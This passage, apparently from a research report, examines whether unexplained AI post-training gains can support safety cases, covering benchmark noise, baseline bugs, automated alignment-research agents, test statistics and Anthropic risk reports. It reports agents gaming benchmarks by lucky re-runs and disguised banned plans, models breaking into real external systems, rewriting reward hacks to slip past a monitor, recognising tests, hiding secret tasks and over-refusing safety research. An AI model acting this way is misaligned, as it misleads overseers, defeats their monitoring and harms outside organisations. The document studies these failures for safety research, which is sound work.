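The mechanisms could also work together, with their importance depending on the model and its later training, but we would still need to know when each one matters. In January 2026, a developer who had read the study by Tice and colleagues could not have predicted what would happen in a larger model with more RL. The negative result in March would not have led them to expect Anthropic's report in May that document training was part of the alignment training that had improved its models since Claude Opus 4.5.

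Failures are also hard to fix when the mechanism is unknown. Google DeepMind lists changes that seemed to help, such as starting from a pre-trained model, planning each document in more detail and explaining how to trade one trait off against another. The researchers did not test most of these changes separately, so another team would have to copy the whole list or guess which parts to keep.

Two additions to the OpenAI test would better distinguish between the explanations. A fourth run could use documents that discuss AI safety without showing any AI making a choice. If salience is responsible, these should improve the chat scores about as much as the original documents did. The researchers could also repeat all the runs and, after the documents, train each model on the same small set of conversations showing good behaviour. If documents work by determining how the model interprets later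 examples, the gap between the aligned and misaligned versions should widen, including in the agent tasks where it had disappeared.

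## Automated search and repeated runs as checks on a claimed gain

Many of the document-training results came from one run per setting, so some of the differences between them may be due to chance. A gain can also look impressive because the baseline was badly tuned or its software had a bug, in which case the method has no special advantage to explain.

### Small choices in the code

RL researchers had an early warning about this from PPO, which began as a refinement of trust region policy optimisation (TRPO). Many people credited PPO's better results to clipping. In *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) found nine other changes in the standard PPO code that the TRPO baselines lacked, such as rescaling the rewards and lowering the learning rate over time. They trained both algorithms with and without these changes on simulated robots and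 measured the average reward.

| Robot | TRPO | TRPO with code changes | PPO without code changes | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2d | 2,791 | 3,050 | 2,735 | 3,292 |
| Hopper | 2,043 | 2,466 | 2,142 | 2,513 |
| Humanoid | 586 | 1,030 | 674 | 806 |

On Walker2d, standard PPO beat standard TRPO by 501 points, but PPO without the code changes trailed standard TRPO by 56. On Humanoid, TRPO with the changes beat standard PPO. Some of that lead may come from tuning, because Engstrom and colleagues searched for the best set of changes for TRPO but gave PPO the standard set. PPO without clipping did about as well as standard PPO on Humanoid but clearly worse on Walker2d, so clipping may matter for some tasks.

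Later work found many more such details. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) cites a list of 37 that researchers need to reproduce PPO's results on Atari games.

An algorithm can also have an unintended bias. Oertell, Zhan and colleagues gave a policy two choices with the same average reward. GRPO drifted towards whichever choice the starting policy had favoured, while REINFORCE, a simpler RL algorithm, behaved as expected. GRPO's bias may partly explain why random rewards improved some models.

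### Bugs in the baseline

Several recent papers reported that blending SFT and RL works better than running one after the other. *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* (Limozin, Durech and colleagues, 2026) traced much of this advantage to weak SFT baselines. In some of the papers, the weak baselines came from two software bugs. To save memory, training software splits a batch into pieces and adds up their gradients. One bug passed only the first piece's gradients to the optimiser. The other averaged the loss within each piece before averaging across pieces, which gave extra weight to tokens in pieces with little response text.

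Fixing both bugs raised the average score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B after SFT from 48.3 to 54.0, close to the 53.8 that the researchers got with independent software. With RL added, the model averaged 57.0 on mathematics, compared with 53.2 for the best published blend. One blend still did better on tests outside mathematics, scoring 62.5 against 59.9. Another paper's baseline was weak because of its training settings, including a learning rate ten times lower, and better settings added 5.5 points.

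Repeating the faulty runs with new seeds would not have exposed the bugs. Across three seeds, the faulty baseline's average had a standard deviation of only 0.8 points, so its low score was reproducible. The blended methods ran on different software, so the more damaging bug affected only the baseline.

### How much scores vary between runs

*A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of nine models with 20 random seeds each. The standard deviation between seeds was 5 to 15 points, and scores varied most on small tests such as AIME 2024. Changing only the hardware moved one model's score by up to 8 points.

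Much of this variation is ordinary sampling error. If a model has a 30% chance of solving each of the 30 questions on AIME 2024, its score has a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.3\times 0.7}{30}} \approx 0.084$$

or 8.4 points. Independent sampling cannot produce a standard deviation above 9.1 points on such a test, so the reported 15 may be a range of scores instead. In the standardised results, the standard deviations on AIME 2024 are all below 9.

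Hochlehnert and colleagues then re-evaluated published models under the same conditions, with ten seeds for AIME and three for MATH-500. The table gives average accuracy and standard deviation for some of these models.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-1.5B | 28.7 ± 4.8 | 22.3 ± 5.2 | 84.9 ± 0.3 |
| The same after RL (Open-RS1) | 28.9 ± 6.0 | 21.3 ± 4.2 | 85.1 ± 0.8 |
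| The same after RL (DeepScaleR) | 37.0 ± 6.6 | 30.3 ± 4.3 | 87.8 ± 1.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 20.7 ± 3.8 | 8.7 ± 3.9 | 64.3 ± 0.5 |
| The same after RL (Oat-Zero) | 28.0 ± 3.1 | 8.8 ± 2.5 | 79.4 ± 0.3 |

The large gains reported for the Open-RS models disappeared. DeepScaleR's gain on AIME 2024 held up, at about three times the standard error of the difference. Oat-Zero clearly improved on MATH-500 but not on AIME 2025, which could reflect overfitting or contamination. RL can therefore produce real gains, especially when applied to a base model, but a single score on 30 questions is poor evidence of a gain.

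These seeds affected only how a finished model sampled its answers. Training the model again would add further variation.

Chandak, Goel and Prabhu checked the starting scores in seven popular RL papers against official figures and standardised evaluations. Most of the papers had reported scores that were much too low, and in quite a few cases the trained model did worse than the correctly evaluated starting model. In the random-reward experiments, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 49.4% on MATH-500 before training, while Hochlehnert and colleagues measured 64.3%. Random rewards brought it to 70.8%, only 6.5 points above Hochlehnert and colleagues' figure. The true gain could be larger, because a better evaluation might raise the trained model's score too. To find it, researchers would have to test both models with the same settings.

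### Sixteen hundred methods for ten failures

AI agents can now run far more training experiments than a human team. In *A3* (2026), Zhang, Sleight and Benton built an agent that fine-tunes models to reduce failures such as sycophancy. Chen, Wen and Kirchner then ran a larger study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), in which agents proposed 1,601 training methods for ten failures, including deception, sycophancy and jailbreaks.

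For each failure, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 read the literature, proposed methods and tested them on an open model of about two to seven billion parameters. Each method had about 30 minutes of training on one GPU. The agents could see one another's results and reuse their code. On each benchmark, where 1 is a perfect score, a method's result was the share of the possible improvement it achieved:

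$$\text{share closed} = \frac{\text{score}-\text{starting score}}{1-\text{starting score}}$$

A rise from 0.6 to 0.8 closes half the gap to 1.0. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean, across three to five benchmarks, of the share of the gap closed. This mean is zero if a method leaves even one benchmark unimproved.

Chen and colleagues added several safeguards:

- The agents never saw one held-out benchmark for each failure, and the operating system blocked access to its data.
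- Before training, an agent had to write a short paper describing the method and the motivation for it. The system froze this paper so that the agent could not change the story after seeing the result.
- A monitoring model read the code and rejected methods that used benchmark data or learned from a stronger model's outputs.
- An evaluator disqualified methods that clearly damaged general knowledge, mathematics or instruction following.

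For all ten failures, the top-ranked method beat the untrained model on the held-out benchmark. The methods that Chen and colleagues selected for further testing also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. Models trained with these methods did better than the untrained models in almost every audit with Petri, a tool in which one model improvises conversations to provoke misbehaviour.

The check for damage was less strict than it sounds, because the instruction-following test was too small to reliably detect a drop of less than about 11 to 13 points. Scores on that test fell for all ten selected methods, by 9.5 to 12 points in five cases.

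The best methods also beat the best ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers on all seven failures for which the researchers made proposals. But the researchers could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents could learn from every result.

### The luck of the winner

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the agents' best score is biased upwards because it is the highest of roughly 150. Suppose 150 methods are equally good, and each measured score includes independent, normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ. On average, the highest score will be about 2.6σ above the true value, or about 8 points if σ is 3 points. The bias grows slowly with the number of methods, from 1.5σ for ten to 3.2σ for a thousand.

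When the methods really do differ, the winner is partly good and partly lucky. If their true quality is also normally distributed, with standard deviation τ, the average amount of luck in the best of 150 scores is

$$2.6\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\tau^2}}$$

With σ at 3 points and τ at 4, the winner scores 13 points above the average method. About 8.3 of those points are real and 4.7 are luck. A fresh test removes this bias because its noise did not affect which method won.

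However, the test has to be one that wasn't used to choose the method. Chen and colleagues used the held-out benchmarks to choose among the leading methods before running the Petri audits and the larger-model tests, so they treat Petri as the real test. The larger-model results are weaker evidence because those tests used new models but the same held-out benchmarks.

Search can also find real improvements that apply to only one benchmark. In one experiment, a team of agents worked on prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions hidden in the text it is processing. When the agents could see their scores on only one benchmark, their best method closed 70.9% of the gap there, but it widened the gap by 11.9% on a second benchmark and closed only 2.0% of it on a third.

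For two failures, Chen and colleagues also audited methods from different parts of the ranking. Petri scores run from 1 to 10, and lower is safer.

| Failure | Untrained model | Bottom of ranking | 10th percentile | Near the middle | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | 7.5 | 8.1 | 7.0 | 5.4 | 5.7 |
| Prompt injection | 8.7 | 7.8 | 5.6 | 2.5 | 2.1 |

A method from the middle of the ranking did about as well as the winner on deception and nearly as well on prompt injection. This could be due to luck, overfitting to the benchmarks, or a limit on how much such short training can achieve. Four methods per failure are too few to tell which explanation is right.

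The agents sometimes exploited noise deliberately. Chen and colleagues flagged 39 of the 1,601 attempts (2.4%) as cheating, and in 26 of these an agent re-ran an unchanged method hoping for a higher score. One agent called this "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". In other cases, agents copied a benchmark's format or disguised a banned plan. Only one flagged attempt, a lucky re-run, reached the top three in its ranking, and none became a reported method. The monitor may have missed some cheating, although Chen and colleagues believe their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection. *PostTrainBench* (2026) describes cruder cheating by other agents, some of which trained on the test set or submitted a downloaded model instead of training one.

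### From small models to production

A large gain in a small experiment may not carry over to a production model. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had agents look for ways to train a strong model using a weaker model's labels. The agents recovered 97% of the performance lost by not having correct labels, compared with 23% for the best method that two of the researchers had tuned by hand. But when the team tried one of the agents' top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with production software, it improved performance by only 0.5 points, which was within the noise.

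Chen and colleagues had more success with an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.8, from before most of Anthropic's alignment training. They gave the task to Claude Sonnet 5, a slightly less capable model, which could create training data but not change the training method. It tested more than 50 datasets in about 60 hours. The best one had about 2,400 examples built from simple templates and public data. Training on it closed 65% of the gap to a perfect Petri score across the ten failures, compared with 72% for the released Claude Opus 4.8.

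The 65% is the best result from the same kind of audit that guided the search, so it probably includes some luck. Anthropic describes the winning dataset as roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its production alignment procedure, but that procedure must address far more than these ten failures. Chen and colleagues did not test whether the gains would persist after extensive RL on other tasks.

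### Recipes without tested reasons

The frozen papers give a reason for every method, but a good score doesn't show that the reason is correct. The best method for deception, for example, used pairs of prompts that differed only in whether a planted statement was true or false. The agent argued in its paper that this would teach the model to respond to the truth of a statement instead of contradicting everything it was told. But the method also included several other kinds of examples and trained only part of the network, so its score supports only the recipe as a whole. To test the agent's reason, someone could remove the prompts with true statements and see whether the model started to "correct" things that were already right.

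The recipes also became more complex as the search went on. Later methods scored higher, but among methods from the same stage of a search, complexity had little relationship with the score, so some of the added parts may do nothing.

Automated search can help test reasons too. For sycophancy, Chen and colleagues repeated the search with some ingredients banned:

| What the agents could use | Best share of the gap closed, % |
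|---|---|
| SFT, with any permitted data | 4.5 |
| SFT, with public data only | 6.0 |
| SFT and self-distillation with a KL loss, with any permitted data | 18.7 |
| Any permitted method | 26.4 |

This is evidence that the training objective mattered more than the data, although each figure is the best score from a single search, with no held-out test. Across the whole study, 74% of methods used the model's own samples, but this is weak evidence that such samples work better, because the rules banned stronger teachers. In this experiment, being free to use such samples did not help SFT by itself.

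Each such comparison requires another search of 150 or more methods, while a new recipe takes half an hour to train. Agents can therefore produce recipes much faster than researchers can test the reasons for them. Wen and colleagues could still understand their agents' ideas, but expect that optimising only for results will eventually make science "no longer about understanding but merely hill-climbing". Developers could start to test more of these reasons by requiring each frozen paper to include a prediction of a second result that should appear only if the stated reason is correct.

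## What an unexplained gain can support in a safety argument

A developer can use a training recipe without knowing why it works, but the recipe is harder to cite as a reason to think a model is safe, because a safety argument has to cover situations nobody has tested yet.

### Where training enters a safety case

Engineers in hazardous industries set out safety arguments in a safety case. A safety case consists of a claim that a system is safe enough for a stated use, evidence, and an argument for why the evidence supports the claim. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the method to the British nuclear industry, which formally adopted it in 1965.

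Suppose a company wants a model to edit its software. Its main claim is that the model is very unlikely to sabotage the code while the present monitoring is in place. The company can divide this into a claim that the model rarely attempts sabotage and a claim that most attempts fail:

$$P(\text{harm}) = P(\text{attempt})\times P(\text{success}\mid\text{attempt})$$

If the model attempts sabotage in at most one task in 1,000, and at most one attempt in 20 succeeds, sabotage succeeds in at most one task in 20,000. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), which assesses Claude Mythos Preview, also divides the risk into how often the model attempts sabotage and how often an attempt succeeds.

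To support the first claim, the company might say that it trained the model on ethical advice and that this training works, citing a lower rate of misbehaviour on some tests. It still needs to argue why a lower rate on those tests means a low rate of sabotage in the company's own code. Feakins and colleagues found this step missing from a published outline of an AI safety case, which used test evidence as direct support for a claim that the system posed no risk of novel cyberattacks.

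Their broader objection is that AI developers argue mostly from tests of the finished model. Aircraft engineers also test engines, for example by simulating bird strikes, but they consider an engine safe mainly because of decisions they made throughout its design. Feakins and colleagues want AI safety cases to include such decisions, among them changes to pre-training and post-training. Unexplained gains make this difficult. A developer who chose a dataset because models trained on it scored well can only support that choice with another test result, whereas an engineer can explain why a thicker blade survives a bird strike.

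Some researchers doubt that safety cases help. Ryan Greenblatt, whom Feakins and colleagues cite, thinks they harm developers' reasoning and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a good safety case is a way of collecting evidence about risks throughout development, but accept that a bad one can become a rubber stamp. Anthropic called its first published assessment of sabotage risk a "risk report" because the document described the existing level of risk rather than arguing that the risk had reached a level set in advance. Either kind of document needs a reason to think that good test results will carry over to real use.

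### What a clean test record shows

Suppose the company tests its model 300 times and sees no sabotage. If the true failure rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The highest failure rate that would still produce a clean record at least 5% of the time is

$$p_{\max} = 1-0.05^{1/300} \approx 0.99\%$$

The company can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. When many trials produce no failures, this limit is roughly three divided by the number of trials, so showing that failures occur less than once in a million tasks would take about three million trials without a failure.

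This calculation is equally valid whether or not anyone understands why the recipe works, as long as the trials are independent and resemble the situations the claim covers.

It is easy to overstate how many trials are independent. Suppose the 300 trials are 100 runs of each of three scenarios, and the model either always or never fails in a given scenario. The company then has only three independent observations, even if it picked the scenarios at random. If none of the three shows a failure, the upper bound on the share of scenarios in which the model fails is 63%, compared with 1% for 300 independent trials.

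Developers can also invalidate the calculation by choosing a model because it passed. A model with a true failure rate of 1% has a 4.9% chance of passing all 300 trials. If a company trains ten such models and tests each separately, the chance that at least one passes is about 40%. Here too, the chosen model needs a fresh test.

The most serious problem is that some real tasks may not resemble any test. If these make up a share w of the work, and the company knows nothing about the model's behaviour in them, the overall limit becomes

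$$p \le (1-w)\,p_{\max} + w$$

With 2% of tasks unlike any test, the limit is about 3%. Running more of the same tests can never bring it below 2%.

Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which a model might have reached the internet. It found three incidents from 2026, covering six runs, in which Claude models had broken into real systems belonging to other organisations. A random sample of 300 of these transcripts would have had only a 1.3% chance of including any of the six runs.

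But the behaviour was common in at least one of the situations that produced it. The models had been told that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had given them access. When Anthropic recreated this kind of exercise, with no solution inside the permitted systems, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs. Anthropic had never tested a cybersecurity exercise that both gave mixed signals about whether the environment was real and had no permitted solution. A low average failure rate can therefore hide a kind of task in which the model usually fails.

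### Extending the claim to new situations

Knowing the mechanism behind a gain could give the company a reason to expect good behaviour in tasks it has not tested. The premise the company needs depends on how it wants to extend the claim.

| New situation | Further premise | What a mechanism would have to predict |
|---|---|---|
| A larger model | The training has a similar effect at that size | How the effect changes with size |
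| Longer tasks | Good behaviour lasts over many steps | What could wear it down |
| More training on other tasks | Later rewards do not undo the effect | Which rewards would undo it |
| A model that recognises tests | It behaves equally well in real use | Whether the behaviour depends on the belief that it is a test |

Even with a constant failure rate per step, longer tasks are more likely to fail. If the steps are independent, a 0.1% chance of failure at each step gives about a 1% chance of at least one failure over ten steps and 26% over 300. A test of short tasks cannot show whether the rate stays constant on longer ones, and the runs in the 2026 incidents lasted 10 to 34 hours.

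*Broadening the training set for alignment* argues that it is too crude to divide situations into those like the training data and those unlike it. Its example is a network that learns to recognise forks with three or five tines. A four-tined fork is new but lies between familiar cases. A six-tined fork goes beyond them in one important respect, and a two-tined wooden fork seen from below goes beyond them in several. Most current evaluations go only slightly beyond the training data, while relying on a model trained as a chatbot to run the world would go extremely far beyond it.

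Applying this to a safety argument requires knowing which differences matter. People know that the number of tines on a fork matters more than the colour of its handle because they know what a fork is for. Developers who can't explain a training gain may not know whether adding tools matters. Anthropic's experiment with irrelevant tool definitions suggests that it can, but few people would have predicted that.

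Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge several of these limits. They say that gaps in their understanding make new settings hard to predict, and that Claude Opus 4.5's score of 0% on their honeypot tests describes its performance on those tests and does not guarantee safety elsewhere. Their experiments mostly used small and medium-sized Claude models. They saw improvements in every production model from Opus 4.5 onwards, but they have no systematic evidence about how the methods scale.

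Kutasov and colleagues also found that training on scenarios like the honeypots lowered the measured rate of misbehaviour without improving the results of held-out automated audits. They call such training risky because it can "reduce our ability to detect misalignment" while leaving most of the misalignment in place. After such training, 300 clean honeypot runs would still put an upper bound on the failure rate on similar honeypots, but would be much weaker evidence about the rest of the model's behaviour.

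A model that recognises tests creates a similar problem. Suppose it recognises 90% of tests and always behaves well in those, but behaves in the rest as it does in real use. Its real failure rate is then ten times the measured rate, so 300 trials without a failure limit the real rate only to about 10%. If it recognises every test, the trials put no limit on the real rate.

In its system card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reports that the model mentioned being tested much more often than earlier models did, and that tests could largely be told apart from real use by its internal activity. So far this awareness has had only modest effects on the model's behaviour.

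Awareness of a test can also make a model's behaviour look worse. When Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 on a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, the models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated. In a real environment, the same models might behave better, or they might convince themselves that it was simulated, as Mythos 5 appears to have done. Nobody can correct a measured failure rate for test awareness without knowing which would happen.

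### Training evidence in Anthropic's 2026 reports

Anthropic's reports show how much weight a company can put on training in practice. In its February 2026 risk report, which focuses on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic argued that models trained with its current methods were unlikely to have dangerous goals that they pursued consistently. It gave three main reasons:

- **Earlier models:** People had used similar models widely, and Anthropic had seen no signs of such goals.
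- **Training incentives:** Anthropic considered its RL tasks too narrow to encourage a model to seek power. It had Claude Opus 4.5 rate almost all of them for this risk on a scale from 0 to 100, and none scored above 18.
- **Deliberate attempts:** When researchers tried to produce misaligned models, small changes to normal training did not readily make them consistently or subtly misaligned.

None of these reasons requires an explanation of why alignment training works. The first treats the whole training process as a black box with a good record. Anthropic accepted that this is "not a fully general form of argument". The argument depends on experience with a similar model that was not much less capable and had shown no serious warning signs.

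The report also cites training intended to give the model positive character traits. The evidence that this training worked came from the alignment assessment, which Anthropic also used as a separate reason to believe the model was safe, so the two parts of the argument partly rest on the same evidence. METR, an independent evaluator, read an unredacted version of Anthropic's sabotage report on the same model. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR found the evidence generally clear but wanted more analysis in some places.

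By April, Anthropic gave the argument from earlier models less weight for Mythos Preview, because the jump in capability from Opus 4.6 was larger than the jumps between previous releases. It relied more on inspecting the training itself, including with an automated monitor that looked for reward hacking. In a test, a key part of that monitor detected about 90% of known reward hacks often enough to count them as severe. When Mythos Preview could rewrite examples up to 50 times using the monitor's feedback, about 40% of the hacks previously caught fell below that threshold.

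Anthropic also described how it tries to avoid training a model merely to pass its tests. The method resembles the usual separation of training, validation and test data:

1. Audits and monitoring reveal a problem. Anthropic does not train directly on these checks or repeatedly adjust the training to pass them.
2. Researchers build a simple test that reproduces the problem and use it to compare possible remedies.
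3. They train the model on data that differs from both.

Anthropic says it tries to fix subtle problems only when it is confident about the cause. In one case, Claude was refusing too many requests to help with AI safety research. The researchers showed that certain stylistic features of the prompts caused the refusals and traced them to an imbalance in the training data. They fixed the imbalance without training on safety research requests. Because they had isolated a factor and identified part of the mechanism, there is a better reason to expect the improvement to carry over than a higher test score alone would provide. Anthropic has deliberately left some problems, such as unauthorised whistleblowing, alone because it has not investigated their causes thoroughly enough.

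The process also had failures. A technical error let the software that assigns rewards read the model's private reasoning in about 8% of RL episodes, and Anthropic doesn't know whether this affected how openly the model reasons. Anthropic also admitted that it had not known how risky Mythos Preview was when it first gave employees access.

After the cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic looked for the cause of what it calls biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence selectively to justify its actions. It found no single cause in the training of Mythos 5. Biased reasoning appeared in some RL transcripts but did not become more common during training. Although Anthropic could not yet explain biased reasoning, adding more alignment tasks to RL reduced it on a held-out test. Anthropic thinks this may partly explain why newer models do better.

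Anthropic has since raised its estimate of catastrophic alignment risk from "very low" to "low" in the system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, citing greater uncertainty after the incidents. Its pre-release audits had found no sign of misalignment this severe.

In *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, examined the August risk report behind this change. Mowshowitz thinks severe misalignment limited to particular contexts is probably not yet a catastrophic risk, but says Anthropic's arguments mostly amount to "our experience suggests this". Mowshowitz also argues that a model's awareness of being tested matters more if the model really is dangerous. An audit could therefore be reliable for most models but miss a dangerous one.

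Much of Anthropic's case therefore depends on the claim that its models are bad at hiding misbehaviour. Mowshowitz notes that several of its other claims would fail if this one did. The models may also be getting better at hiding it. In one test, models tried to complete a secret task without being noticed. In runs with long written reasoning, earlier models succeeded about 0% of the time, while Mythos Preview succeeded 3.8% of the time. If alignment training were better understood, the case would depend less on models being bad at hiding misbehaviour.

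### The dispute over alchemy

Machine learning researchers argued about unexplained methods long before these reports. In a 2017 talk at NIPS, a leading AI conference, Ali Rahimi compared machine learning to alchemy because it relied on tricks that worked well but nobody really understood.

In *An Addendum to Alchemy*, Rahimi and Recht (2017) asked mainly for better experiments rather than more mathematics. They did not object to inventing useful methods before explaining them, and they praised one that they said they did not understand, but they called "because it worked" a "justification of last resort". They also pointed out that practitioners adjust the design of their models until the usual training algorithm works, so switching to a better algorithm can produce a worse model. A post-training recipe could depend on its pipeline in the same way, and stop working when the developer changes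 another stage.

In *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, Yann LeCun rejects the comparison with alchemy. He points out that the telescope came before the theory of optics, the steam engine before thermodynamics and the aeroplane before the theory of flight. He argues that theorists tend to study simple phenomena until a more complex one becomes important in practice, and that insisting on theoretical guarantees led researchers to neglect neural networks for more than ten years, despite good evidence that they worked.

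LeCun's examples are a good reason to keep using unexplained methods, but they do not show how far to trust those methods. Steam engines worked before anyone had a theory of heat, but their boilers sometimes exploded. The blog post *Looking for car keys under the streetlight* (2018) gives an example closer to AI safety, cryptography before it had a mathematical theory. A cipher that has survived every known attack may still fail against a new one. Similarly, an alignment method that passes every existing test may fail when a capable model finds an option the testers missed.

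Rahimi and several colleagues later recommended removing parts of an algorithm one at a time and running basic sanity checks on its results, according to the Live Science article *Google AI Expert*. The random-reward experiments show why such checks are useful, because the original gain was reproducible but did not depend on correct rewards.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares are much more pessimistic in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that companies grow AIs instead of designing them, and that a method which works on weak AIs may fail on the first one able to overpower its developers, after which nobody would get a second try. If they are right, a good record with earlier models offers little reassurance about that one. But their argument is a weaker objection to a narrow claim about a present model that cannot overpower its developers.

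Two networks can perform equally well on their training data but compute their answers in different ways, and so behave differently on new inputs. *You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) concludes from this that standard tests cannot provide enough assurance for widely used general-purpose systems. It calls for a statistical theory that connects patterns in the training data to structures inside the model, and those structures to the model's behaviour in new situations.

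In the crew-assignment experiment by Baines and colleagues, for example, a test drawn from the ambiguous training examples could not have distinguished the model that followed the charter from the one that chose the cheapest crew. The kind of theory that Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues want might have predicted the difference. That is a reason to do the research, but a safety case cannot yet rely on such a theory because none covers the data and models that companies use.

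Outsiders also need more information to judge these arguments. Companies have published few details about which parts of training make their leading models behave well. Even in its detailed report on Mythos Preview, Anthropic removed some material about earlier models and training to protect its intellectual property.

### The comparison with medicine

Defenders of an empirical approach can point to medicine. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone explained how it relieves pain, and they still don't fully understand how lithium treats bipolar disorder. They rely on controlled trials and continued monitoring of patients. Perhaps similar evidence should be enough for AI training methods that no one can yet explain.

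Medicine also shows that a plausible mechanism cannot replace a trial. Doctors once gave heart attack survivors certain drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats, which were associated with sudden death. The drugs did suppress them, but in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, which began in the 1980s, more than twice as many patients died on two of these drugs as on a placebo. Training that lowers a honeypot score without improving results on wider audits is a milder example of improving a measurement without improving the outcome it is meant to predict.

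Medical trials can support broader claims because human bodies are alike in many ways and change little from year to year. A company may release several models in one year, each with different abilities and training. Regulators can approve a generic drug without new versions of all the original trials if the manufacturer shows that it contains the same active ingredient and reaches the bloodstream in a similar way. Anthropic's argument from earlier models also depends on similarity, but nobody has an equivalent test for whether two models are similar in the ways that matter for safety.

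Patients usually know they are in a drug trial, so researchers use placebos to separate the effects of that knowledge from those of the drug. A model might behave differently because a regulator will see the results, whereas a patient's liver does not process a drug differently for that reason. Adding a control group of models that also recognise the test would not remove this problem.

Model failures can also spread differently from drug side effects. A side effect may harm one patient in 10,000, and doctors can stop prescribing the drug once they see a pattern. Every copy of a model has the same weights, so a situation that makes one copy fail will probably make the others fail too. If many copies encounter that situation on the same day, monitoring may catch the failures too late.

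In other respects, AI developers have an advantage over drug researchers because they can run experiments on a model that would be impossible on a patient. They can copy the model, give it the same task thousands of times, change one detail and inspect its internal activity. They can also retrain it from the same starting point with one part of the training removed. The medical comparison supports using unexplained methods when the evidence is strong, but it also sets a standard that AI developers often don't meet, even though they have the tools to do so.

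### What can partly replace a mechanism

Held-out evaluations are the most direct substitute for an explanation. Kutasov and colleagues used them to gather evidence that honeypot training had a narrow effect and advice training had a broader one. But such a test becomes less useful once developers learn from it. Anthropic has added exercises based on the cybersecurity incidents to its pre-release tests. This makes a repeat less likely, but success on those exercises will be weaker evidence about unforeseen failures. Mowshowitz makes a similar point about the eight routes to catastrophe that Anthropic considers. If the company designed its safeguards with those eight in mind, showing that each is unlikely is little evidence about other routes.

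Replication by other laboratories tests whether a gain depends on one company's models, software or evaluations. Kutasov and colleagues call for such replication and warn that other companies may find that undocumented details matter. OpenAI's mostly null result with alignment documents revealed a limit that the original study could not have found, so even a failed replication can be useful. Agreement between companies is weaker evidence if they train on similar data and use similar tests.

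Dose-response experiments vary the amount of training and check whether the effect changes with it. In one comparison by Kutasov and colleagues, models that knew more about Claude's constitution after document training also tended to do better on open-ended questions about its values and to blackmail less. This makes it less likely that the improvement was due to chance. However, the smaller datasets were not random samples of the larger ones, so the datasets differed in more than size.

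A dose-response relationship can also appear on the wrong measure, as it did when more honeypot data improved the honeypot scores. Researchers need to measure the response on a test unlike the training data. They should also look for a dose at which the benefit stops or reverses, because otherwise they may assume in the safety case that more training is always better.

Predictions registered in advance can test an explanation before researchers know the whole mechanism. Suppose a team claims to know what makes advice training effective, and uses this to predict which dataset in each of five new pairs will work better. If the comparisons are independent, guessing would get all five right only about 3% of the time. If the explanation would always give the right answer, five correct predictions multiply its odds relative to guessing by 32.

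Correct predictions help a safety argument only if they were difficult to make. A team could easily predict that a large dataset will work better than a tiny one without understanding anything about alignment. A better test would be to predict, before training a larger model, which kinds of misbehaviour will decrease and which will not. The team should also publish its failed predictions, since five successes chosen from 50 attempts would be weak evidence.

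A company can also narrow its claim. It could say that one version of a model, with a particular set of tools, fails in fewer than 1% of tasks like those it tested, rather than that its training makes models safe. A test record with no failures can support this narrower claim even if the company can't explain why the training works, but the company can no longer rely on the claim once it changes the model or gives it new kinds of work. For anything the claim doesn't cover, the company has to restrict the model or rely on monitoring.

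But monitoring can fail for the same reason as training. Anthropic tested whether its newer monitors would have caught the 2026 incidents. One type, which reads a model's reasoning after the event, missed the Mythos 5 case because it also accepted the model's claim that everything was simulated. Monitors that can block actions as they happen caught such behaviour reliably. In the company's calculation at the start of this section, a monitor that misses one attempt in 20 on average might miss most of the attempts caused by biased reasoning. Where the effects of training are uncertain, a developer that relies on monitoring has to test its monitors on the failures that training leaves behind.
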